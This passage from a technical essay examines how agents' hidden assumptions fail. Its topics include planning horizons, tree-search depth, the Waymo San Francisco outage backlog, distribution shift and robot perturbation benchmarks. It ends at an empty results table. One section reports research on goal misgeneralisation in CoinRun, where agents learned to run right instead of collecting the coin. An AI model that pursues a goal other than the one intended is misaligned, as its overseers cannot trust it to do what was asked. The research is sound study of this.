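The experiments are more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and simulated many data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 short trajectories for each. They built a model from every data set, planned with values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.99, and scored the resulting policies in the true MDP with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$. On average, the best planning value was below about 0.65 at every data size and rose with more data.

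The experiments used random MDPs with average rewards between 0 and 1 and no catastrophes, and they measured loss averaged over states. These conditions differ from those of an agent that has to avoid a rare disaster sixty steps ahead. A planning discount factor of 0.65 would reduce a penalty of 1000 at that distance to almost nothing. Designers therefore have to judge whether model errors or giving distant harm too little weight would be worse in their task.

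Jiang and colleagues also tried choosing the planning value by cross-validation. They fitted one model to part of the data, planned with it, and evaluated the policy in a second model fitted to the rest. This came close to the best fixed value at every data size, though no single fixed value was best at all sizes. But both models come from the same recordings, so the method cannot correct for a factor missing from the recordings. More data of the same kind will not correct for it either, and will favour a longer horizon even though the model is still wrong.

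Later work explains when a lower discount factor helps. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for several learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a standard way to reduce overfitting. In their experiments, the benefit depended strongly on the size and distribution of the data, and on how quickly the influence of the starting state faded. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies a weakness, which is that the correction is equally strong for all state-action pairs. Lowering the discount factor acts like mixing every estimated transition distribution with a uniform one in the same proportion, so a road the truck has driven a thousand times gets the same correction as one it has driven twice, although only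 the second estimate needs it.

How much an agent loses with a short horizon also depends on the task. Jiang, Singh and Tewari studied this for accurate models in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, and Lefebvre and Durand extended the analysis to estimated ones. If actions hardly affect which state comes next, an agent loses little by ignoring the future. Lefebvre and Durand also found support for shorter horizons when the agent sees only part of the state. Their theory assumes that the agent remembers everything relevant from the past, but the crossing robot forgets its last failure.

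The same trade-off appears in agents that plan with learned neural models. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the horizon on four simulated control tasks without retraining the model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, reward on three of the four tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the default setting, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found a related decline in language-model agents, with every model's plans becoming less correct as the number of steps to predict rose from one to three.

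Testing the model one step ahead may not reveal the problem. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model on a navigation task, and the version with the smallest one-step error was the worst for long-horizon planning. The comparison can't establish why, because it covered only three versions and they also differed in how much past input they used. One remedy is to vary the planning horizon during operation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) trained an agent to estimate how much its model's errors add up around each state, and to plan further ahead where they add up slowly.

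### The number and depth of simulated futures

Designers who use Monte Carlo tree search decide how many simulations to run and how many steps each should last. Both numbers limit which dangers the agent can detect.

Suppose a disaster occurs in one simulated future in a thousand. The probability that 500 independent simulations all miss it is

$$(1-0.001)^{500} \approx 0.61$$

If the disaster costs 100,000, its true expected cost is 100. The agent estimates this expected cost as 0 in 61% of decisions, 200 in 30% and at least 400 in the remaining 9%. These estimates are correct on average, but when the estimate is 0, the agent plans as though the disaster could not happen. It needs about 3,000 simulations for a 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once.

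In real tree search, the simulations depend on one another because the solver uses early results to decide which actions to explore further. The solver also has to divide its simulations among actions. If each of five actions gets 100 simulations, the chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand disaster after any given action is about 90%. The number of simulations also depends on the hardware. A processor that overheats and runs at half speed completes 250 simulations in the time allowed for 500, which raises the chance of a miss from 61% to 78%. Running more simulations helps only if the model contains the event. Designers can also make the solver sample a known rare event more often and correct for this in the averages, but they have to know which event to choose.

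Greater depth lets the agent plan further ahead but leaves fewer simulations for each sequence of actions. With five actions, there are 125 possible sequences of three actions and nearly ten million sequences of ten. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of depth in RockSample, a problem in which a robot collects rocks, using an accurate simulator. They tried depths of up to 20 steps with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. A designer who doubles the depth without increasing the number of simulations may therefore make the agent worse.

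The right depth also depends on the size of the environment. Israelsen and colleagues tested solvers of different depths for the doughnut truck on a network of 13 junctions and one of 45. On the small network, depths of 6 to 10 did about equally well and depths of 1 to 3 did much worse. On the large network, where they tried every third depth from 1 to 28 and allowed ten times as many simulations, only depths of 22 and 28 matched the reference solver, which had a depth of 25. With a depth of 9, which is adequate on the small network, the truck would perform badly on the large one, even though only the map differs between the two MDPs.

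On the large network, a depth of 1 also did better than depths of 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a solver with moderate foresight predicts the gang's approach but doesn't search far enough ahead to find a way past it, so the truck delays and incurs penalties. An engineer who compared only depths of 1 and 4 could easily conclude that looking ahead does not help.

### Measuring the quality of a solver

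Israelsen and colleagues made these comparisons with a *solver quality indicator*, a score that an agent can use to judge whether its solver is good enough for a task. Ideally, the agent's policy would be compared with the optimal one, but an agent that could compute the optimal policy would not need an approximate solver. They therefore compare the agent's "candidate" solver with a "trusted" solver, which may use far more time and memory than the agent has while operating.

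Different solvers represent policies in different ways, so the score compares the rewards that the policies earn. The calculation has four steps:

1. Simulate the task many times with each solver's policy, and describe each set of total rewards by its mean and standard deviation.
2. Measure how little the two distributions overlap, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.
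3. Scale this distance by the square root of the gap between the two means, expressed as a fraction of the whole range of rewards seen across the training tasks. This keeps a trivial difference from looking serious.
4. Give the result a positive sign if the candidate earns more on average and a negative sign if it earns less, then convert it to a score between 0 and 2.

A score of 1 means that the candidate and trusted solvers are equally good. A score near 0 means that the candidate is much worse. A score near 2 means that it is much better, which would also show that the trusted solver was a poor standard for this task. The paper's worked examples match this behaviour, but two of its equations do not, because one has a reversed sign and the other divides by five where it should multiply.

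To avoid running the trusted solver before every delivery, Israelsen and colleagues ran it in advance on 341 random road networks and trained two neural networks to predict the mean and spread of its rewards from features of the task. The agent can then compare its own simulated rewards with the prediction for a road network on which the trusted solver was never run.

They used this method to vary how reliably the truck goes where the agent steers it. The trusted solver had a depth of 8. When the truck took the chosen road 75% of the time, a solver of depth 3 scored slightly worse than the trusted one, and a solver of depth 1 scored much worse. At 25%, the depth 3 solver scored slightly better than the trusted one, and the depth 1 solver scored only moderately worse. This is expected if long plans lose their advantage when the truck seldom follows them.

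The score has its own parameters and assumptions. In one artificial example, the same pair of reward distributions scored 0.667 when the range of rewards was 5 and 0.002 when it was 0.05, so the choice of training tasks can turn a mild warning into a severe one. The calculation also assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, but the truck's rewards form two clusters, one for deliveries and one for captures. Most importantly, both solvers use the same MDP, so if it leaves out the fact that a bridge is closed, both will plan to cross the bridge and the candidate may score a perfect 1.

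### The time step

An MDP divides time into steps, and the length of a step affects the meaning of every other number. For example, the doughnut truck has to arrive within ten steps to break even, which is ten minutes if a step lasts one minute. If an engineer shortens the step to thirty seconds for finer control without changing the rewards, the truck has only five minutes.

The effect of a discount factor also depends on how often the agent decides. For an agent that decides once a second with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1000 one minute ahead counts as 547. If the agent decides ten times a second with the same setting, the penalty is 600 steps away and counts as 2.4. To keep the old weighting, the engineer has to raise the discount factor to about 0.999. Similarly, a search depth of ten steps now covers one second instead of ten.

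A model with long time steps leaves out events that happen within a step. A truck at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in one second, and an agent with one-second steps cannot change its decision during that time. A model can also miss a capture if it counts the truck as caught only when the gang and the truck occupy the same junction at the same step. If they start at neighbouring junctions and swap places, the model records no capture, although they would meet on the road between the junctions.

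Shorter time steps leave less time to compute each decision. A processor that can run 500 simulations a second can run only 50 per decision if it makes ten decisions a second, and its chance of missing the one-in-a-thousand disaster rises to 95%. Any deliberate pause relies on a similar assumption about time, as Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe did.

### The threshold for asking a person

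Many agents ask a person for help when they are not confident enough to act. The best threshold for asking depends on how long the answer takes as well as on how cautious the agent should be. Suppose a mistake carries a penalty of 1000, each second of waiting carries a penalty of 1, and the person is always right. If answers take 5 seconds, the agent should ask whenever its chance of a mistake is above 0.5%. If they take 450 seconds, it should ask only above 45%. An agent that keeps the 0.5% threshold would then accept a waiting penalty of 450 to avoid an expected penalty of as little as 5. A third option, such as pulling over, may be better than either acting or waiting in place, but the agent can choose it only if the designers have provided it.

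The delay depends in turn on how many other agents are asking. Imagine a fleet of 800 robots whose support staff can clear 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each robot asks once every 40 minutes, which makes 20 requests a minute, and the staff answer almost at once. Then something happens across the city that makes every robot less sure of itself, and 70 requests arrive each minute. The backlog grows by 30 a minute:

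$$(70-40)\times 10 = 300 \text{ requests waiting after ten minutes}, \qquad \frac{300}{40} = 7.5 \text{ minutes}$$

A robot that asks now will wait 7.5 minutes, or 450 seconds. Even if requests immediately fall back to 20 a minute, the staff will need another 15 minutes to clear the queue. Every robot has followed the same sensible rule as the day before, but the rule was designed on the assumption that the fleet was a certain size and that the robots would not all need help at once. With 200 robots, the same event would produce 17.5 requests a minute, and the same staff would keep up easily.

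### The San Francisco power outage

Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes, however, a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for the answer. The worker does not drive the car.

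According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave state regulators, the company detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stood still at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its taxi service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

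Three days after the outage, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The cars could therefore recognise and handle a dark signal. The post attributed the delays to a backlog created by a "concentrated spike" in requests. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. The company was now adapting it to its "current scale". The rule depended on a person answering quickly, a condition that had held while the fleet and the outages were small but failed in this outage. Waymo has not said whether anyone had written that condition down.

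Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of a stop where the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car later drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total does not measure how often the confirmation rule failed.

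*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third. In seven incidents the cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late.

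Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also backed up. Dispatchers called it 31 times for a total of 2 hours 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes. There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in all without getting an effective response. The city acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the outage using its records, and says that its busy staff under-reported incidents.

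Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, also considered this, but suggested that Waymo might lack a good system for sorting and assigning requests when they exceed capacity, which could make delays spiral. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering one car's request might achieve nothing until another car had moved. Waymo's later account supports the view that there were too many requests. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, described by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had also slowed answers on the emergency line. It had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. It declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders cannot calculate how much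 spare capacity it had.

Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. Both descriptions may be fair. Dark signals were familiar and Waymo had planned for them, but hundreds of cars reaching them at once put a load on the staff that smaller outages had not.

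Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so the company can respond sooner. Waymo also told the city that it had increased training for its emergency line staff and introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first. San Francisco wants more, and has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and joint exercises to test them.

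In May 2026, state regulators asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion of the service. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December outage. Commission staff ruled that the agency's objections were outside the scope of the approval and directed broader policy questions to a separate rulemaking.

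By then, Waymo cars had also contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor had asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reported on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through streets flooded by a storm, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Marking a region as blacked out does not help a car that has already stopped at a flooded street.

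## Training data and the situations it leaves out

Many agents learn how to act from data instead of following a plan computed from an engineer's model. In *imitation learning*, an agent copies an expert's recorded actions. In *reinforcement learning*, it tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns from the rewards. Some agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts the results of each action. Designers of learning agents set fewer numbers by hand, but they assume that the data resemble the conditions in which the agents will work.

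### What a policy takes from its data

Imitation learning typically looks for the policy with the smallest average error on the recorded examples:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(\pi(x_i),\, a_i\bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is a recorded situation, $a_i$ is what the expert did in it, and $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. A situation that never occurs in the data adds nothing to this sum, so the policy's behaviour there depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates. A common situation counts for more than a rare one, so a policy can score well while handling the rare one badly. If two features always vary together, the sum is the same whichever one the policy uses.

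With $P_{\text{train}}$ for probabilities in the data and $P_{\text{op}}$ for those in operation, distribution shift can be written as

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, a) \neq P_{\text{op}}(x, a)$$

where $a$ is now the right action in situation $x$. The difference can take three forms:

- Some situations are absent from the data, so $P_{\text{train}}(x) = 0$ but $P_{\text{op}}(x) > 0$. A robot trained only in summer meets snow.
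- Known situations occur in new proportions. The crossing robot met fog at 10% of its crossings in the test district and at 60% in the harbour town.
- A cue $c$ stops predicting the right action, so $P_{\text{train}}(a \mid c) \neq P_{\text{op}}(a \mid c)$. A robot learns that a lit window means an open shop, then moves to a town where shops leave their lights on all night.

These forms can overlap, but they need different remedies. When only the proportions have changed, designers can weight each example by $P_{\text{op}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$. If the crossing robot's designers had recorded visibility, they could have weighted clear crossings by $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$ and foggy ones by $0.6/0.1 = 6$, and predicted the harbour town's 6.04% failure rate from the test district's data. Weighting can't account for a situation absent from the data, because it would require dividing by zero,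 so the designers need new data or another source of knowledge.

### Two policies that fit the same data

Suppose a delivery robot learns when to cross at a pedestrian light by copying a human operator. In 1,000 recordings, the operator crossed whenever the light was green and waited whenever it was red. The people nearby always did the same. One policy that fits these recordings follows the light, and another follows the people:

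| Light | People nearby | Recordings | Policy that follows the light | Policy that follows the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Walking | 400 | Cross | Cross |
| Red | Standing | 600 | Wait | Wait |
| Green | Standing | 0 | Cross | Wait |
| Red | Walking | 0 | Wait | Cross |

Both policies match the operator in all 1,000 recordings, so testing them on held-out recordings would not distinguish them. In a town where people walk on red in 5% of the situations the robot meets, the policy that follows people will cross against the light in those situations.

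When data leave several such policies equally good, the problem is called *underspecification*, the subject of D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A million more recordings from the same street would not help. A few recordings in which the operator waited while others crossed on red would show that following people is wrong, although a learning algorithm may still accept a policy that gets a handful of examples wrong out of a million.

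The number of policies that fit the recordings can be enormous. Two yes-or-no features give four situations and 16 possible policies, of which four fit the recordings above. Ten such features give 1,024 situations. If the recordings contain 200 of them, $2^{824}$ policies fit. The learning algorithm returns only one, and which one may depend on the structure of the network, its random starting values and how easy each feature is to detect.

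### Causal confusion in imitation learning

In the example, the red light caused the operator to wait and the people to stand still. A policy that follows the people relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. De Haan and colleagues' *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a basic problem of learning from an expert.

The expert's previous action is a common false cue. Suppose a driver switches between driving and standing still in one time step out of a hundred. A policy that always repeats the previous action will match the recordings 99% of the time, but if it controls a car that starts at a standstill, the car will never move. The policy scores well on the recordings because the previous action there is always the expert's, whereas after deployment it is the policy's own.

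De Haan and colleagues tested a remedy in simplified environments with a misleading feature added to the state. Their method first learns to describe the situation as a set of separate features. It then trains a policy that can take any subset of those features as the supposed causes of the expert's actions. Finally, it tries subsets in the environment to find one that works. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, from 1,024 for ten features to over a billion for thirty. The researchers also saw signs of causal confusion in more natural settings, but they validated the remedy only in the simplified ones.

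*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addressed only the case where the false cue is the previous action. Because the cue is known in advance, the method is simpler and needs no access to the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues instead worked out which features to hide from the policy by using the designers' ability to choose the starting state. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a real cause, and they applied it to two simple control tasks.

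No general solution has followed. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews the known cases and finds that each has needed its own fix or the expensive help of an expert who corrects the policy as it runs. Nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. Researchers disagree about why these failures occur, and some blame feedback between a policy's actions and its later inputs rather than confusion about causes. The 2026 paper analyses one design in which the input already contains part of the correct answer. Copying the input is then an exact solution to the training problem, which no amount of data removes.

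### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent could still reach the end of the level but often missed the coin on the way. They counted these runs separately from those in which the agent died or got stuck, because only the runs that reached the end without the coin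 suggest that the agent had learned to move right instead of to collect coins.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training with 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the difference of 3.63 points may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The paper also presents a method that lets an agent keep learning in the test levels without reward information. An agent trained this way turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

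More varied training data also help. In the 2021 experiments, goal misgeneralisation became less common as the share of training levels with randomly placed coins rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that a little variety can be enough. Spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level broke the link between the coin and the end of the level, and agents trained this way learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

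Another approach is to let the agent ask a supervisor for help. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that this consistently improved performance in CoinRun. However, agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all, which would make it a poor way to detect that the coin had moved.

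### Perturbation tests of robot policies

Robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input show similar failures. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Many policies succeed in over 90% of LIBERO episodes. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in almost invisible shifts in the objects' starting positions. A *perturbation test* deliberately changes a condition and measures success again.

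In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under changes to seven conditions. For example, they moved the camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. The models' average success rate fell by 62 percentage points when the camera changed and by 60 when the robot arm started in a different pose. It fell by 40 points with image noise, about 30 each with changes to lighting and object layout, 25 with reworded instructions and 23 with new backgrounds.

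A model's success rate can fall only modestly when instructions are reworded, even if the model doesn't understand them. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, the model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle that the robot was supposed to pick up, and the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. The arm also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. In LIBERO's training data, the scene is usually enough to identify the task and the objects stay in familiar places, so a policy can succeed without reading the instruction or finding the object.

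Fei and colleagues turned their changes into a benchmark of 10,030 test tasks. They also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional trajectories from varied scenes. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, took another route. They first trained their model on about 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations from other sources, along with still images and videos of people, and then on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark:

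| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT with varied training | CogACT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | 93.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | 95.5 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 99.6 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 99.4 |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 95.9 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| All test tasks | 67.9 | 79.5 | 94.6 |

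The best new models are therefore much more robust, but others published in late 2026 vary widely. *E0.5* (2026) reports 88.8% on the same benchmark, and changes to the camera and starting pose were still among the harder ones. A model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) fell from 96.8% on LIBERO to 80.0%. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2% overall, from 80.4% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 53.3% at the hardest. One model in Liang and colleagues' comparison, OpenWAM-α, scored 99.3% on LIBERO but 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus, so a near-perfect score on the standard test is weak evidence of robustness.

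The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists two results for a model called π0, 53.6% as first published and 69.4% in a rerun. In the rerun, its success rate with a changed camera rose from 13.8% to 61.0%. According to *ELMO* (2026), the instruction given to the policy can include labels that reveal the perturbation unless testers remove them. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that the camera tests leave the robot's wrist camera unchanged, so a policy can use it to compensate for the change.

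Newer models still do badly when the robot has to change its actions. On the LIBERO-PRO tests, CogACT2 succeeded in 98.9% of episodes with reworded instructions and 87.7% with restyled objects, but in only 32.7% with moved objects and 33.5% with changed tasks. The last two scores were the highest among the 12 models compared.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, got better results on these changes from a language model that reasons before each move, which they trained by reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Its success rate fell from 74.4% on LIBERO to 57.4% on a new task in a familiar scene. By the figures they cite, π0.5, a successor to π0 that learned from demonstrations, fell from 96.9% to 0.75%. Liang and colleagues report 25.3% for π0.5 on changed tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Tang and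 colleagues suggest that reasoning explains their model's advantage, which is plausible, but the two models also differ in size and training. Reasoning is also slow, taking about 4.3 seconds per move even on fast hardware.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) extends the tests to 17 policies and 42 kinds of change, 20 of which happen while the robot is working. The policies lost 25 to 42 points when a change was in place from the start, and 17 to 33 when it came partway through. When the researchers added a fixed delay or altered how often the robot received or updated its commands, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in 5% of episodes or fewer, while the other two succeeded in 72% and 87%. Most of the policies apparently depended on the timing in their training data.

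All of these tests took place in simulation. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier benchmarks that such policies are usually more sensitive to camera position and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting and background texture.

### Simulators and domain randomisation

A simulator can produce as much training data as the computing budget allows, but every example follows rules that someone chose, such as how slippery the floor is, how long a command takes to reach the motors and which objects can appear. Designers who train an agent in a simulator assume that these rules are close enough to reality.

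*Domain randomisation* weakens this assumption by changing the simulator's parameters between training episodes. If $\xi$ stands for the parameters, the designers choose a distribution $p(\xi)$ and look for the policy with the highest average reward over it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\bigl[R(\pi, \xi)\bigr]$$

where $R(\pi, \xi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects in a simulator with parameters $\xi$. RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, can vary clutter, background textures, lighting, table height and the wording of instructions. Liang and colleagues trained CogACT2 once on unvaried scenes and once on a mixture of unvaried and randomised ones. The model trained only on unvaried scenes succeeded in 74.0% of randomised episodes. Adding randomised scenes to its training raised its success in such episodes from 43% to 100% for lifting a pot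 and from 42% to 99% for moving a can, but only from 43% to 61% for hanging up a mug.

Randomisation covers only the parameters that somebody chose to vary, and only the range they chose. Take a delivery robot that travels at 2 metres per second and has learned to brake half a metre before the kerb. In a simple model of friction, its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the friction between wheels and ground, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If the designers vary $\mu$ between 0.5 and 0.9, the robot needs between 0.23 and 0.41 metres to stop, so braking at half a metre always works in training. On wet leaves with $\mu = 0.3$, it needs 0.68 metres and rolls 18 centimetres past the kerb. Varying the lighting or the robot's mass as well would not have helped, because neither affects the stopping distance in this model.

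Widening the range to include $\mu$ as low as 0.1 means allowing for a stopping distance of about 2 metres. If the robot cannot sense how slippery the ground is, it must brake that early everywhere or drive more slowly.

Tests in simulation have the same limitation. None of the 42 changes in LIBERO-Pro2.0 affects mass, friction, stiffness or damping, so a policy could pass them all without having handled a slippery object.

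Training in a simulator can still produce useful behaviour in the real world. Tang and colleagues' final model, trained on two simulated benchmarks, succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never controlled before. The same model before robot training succeeded in none, and a version trained only on LIBERO succeeded in seven. The model chooses where the robot's hand should go, and the robot's own controller moves the arm there. The model therefore doesn't have to learn much of the arm's physics, but it relies on the controller, and a poor controller can miss the target.

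### How far more data solves the problem

Some of these results support the view that larger and more varied data will remove such failures. CogACT2 performs well under changes that made most models fail a year earlier. Training on more varied data raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with a changed camera from 55.6% to 92.8%, and in CoinRun, modest variation in the coin's position was enough to remove the failure.

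However, the improvement may not carry over to other tests. On LIBERO-Pro2.0, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with varied training averaged 59.2% when changes were in place from the start, compared with 59.3% for the version without that training. When changes came partway through, the figures were 63.8% and 64.3%. In two of the four groups of tasks, the version with varied training failed every episode with displaced or misaligned cameras, though it had done very well on LIBERO-Plus's camera changes. LIBERO-Pro2.0 uses only eight test tasks, so small differences mean little, but a large general gain should have been visible.

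LIBERO-Pro2.0 also reports results for π0.5 after extra training on 800 trajectories with five types of change and 800 ordinary ones. The test used the same types of change on tasks left out of this training. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With changed cameras, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. Even when training data include the types of change an agent will face, the agent may therefore learn to handle some much better than others.

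Learned world models have a similar limit. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a robot policy proposed eight actions and a world model helped choose among them. This raised success from 65% to 77% on the main tasks, and from 25% to 49% on new variants of familiar objects. Success stayed near zero with new objects or motions, because a world model cannot select a good action that the policy never proposes.

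Covering every situation is even harder when changes can occur together. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, five policies succeeded in 87% to 99% of episodes when an object's appearance changed and in 70% to 88% when an opening became harder to fit things into. When the two changes were combined, the policies succeeded in only 9% to 13% of episodes. All five scores are close to one in eight, so the combination may have made seven of the eight test tasks nearly impossible for every policy. The benchmark's 42 kinds of change can form 861 pairs and 11,480 groups of three, far more than its developers tested.

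## Assumptions that language-model agents supply for themselves

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program, called a scaffold, that lets the model use tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. Its designers write general instructions and choose the tools, but they usually don't specify a list of state variables. Instead of a state, the agent has a *context*, the text and images that the model receives before each decision. The context contains the user's request, descriptions of the tools and the results of earlier tool calls.

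Much of this material is in the context only because the agent retrieved it. If the agent doesn't check whether a file has a backup, that information is missing from its context, just as the weather is missing from the doughnut truck's state. An engineer can see from the truck's design that it omits the weather, but a language-model agent may check for a backup in one task and not in the next, so its designers can't list in advance everything it will assume.

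### One request from instruction to result

A scenario from Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, shows where such assumptions enter. An iPhone user asks an agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can wear one earbud each and listen to a podcast. The agent receives this request and a list of things it can do with the phone's Bluetooth, audio settings, podcast app and volume. To find out how any of these are currently set, it has to call a tool that reads the setting. Unstated assumptions can enter at four points:

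- **Instruction.** The user asks for a connection but wants both people to hear the podcast. An agent that stops once the AirPods are connected assumes that a connection is enough.
- **Context.** Stereo sound sends a different channel to each ear, so each listener may miss part of it. The phone has a "mono audio" setting that mixes the channels, but it is off, and the left-right balance is far to the right. An agent that does not read these settings assumes that they suit two listeners.
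- **Tool call.** The agent turns on mono audio. This does not change the balance, so one earbud stays much louder than the other. An agent that goes no further treats the two settings as if they were independent.
- **Changed environment.** Turning on mono audio pauses the podcast. An agent that does not restart it assumes that its action had no other effect.

In the run that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter print in full, the agent took eight steps and avoided all four mistakes. It read the audio settings before changing them, centred the balance and restarted the podcast. Across 11 models, 89% turned on mono audio, but only 11% also centred the balance.

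### Requirements that users leave unsaid

The complete test has 205 scenarios based on actions available on an iPhone. Some require the agent to infer a goal from the circumstances. Others require it to avoid irreversible harm, protect private information or allow for a user's disability. A second language model simulates the phone by following written rules that the agent cannot see. The agent passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion on a list, such as checking for a backup before deleting a file.

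Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models. The table shows a selection, with results in per cent:

| Model | Scenarios passed | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
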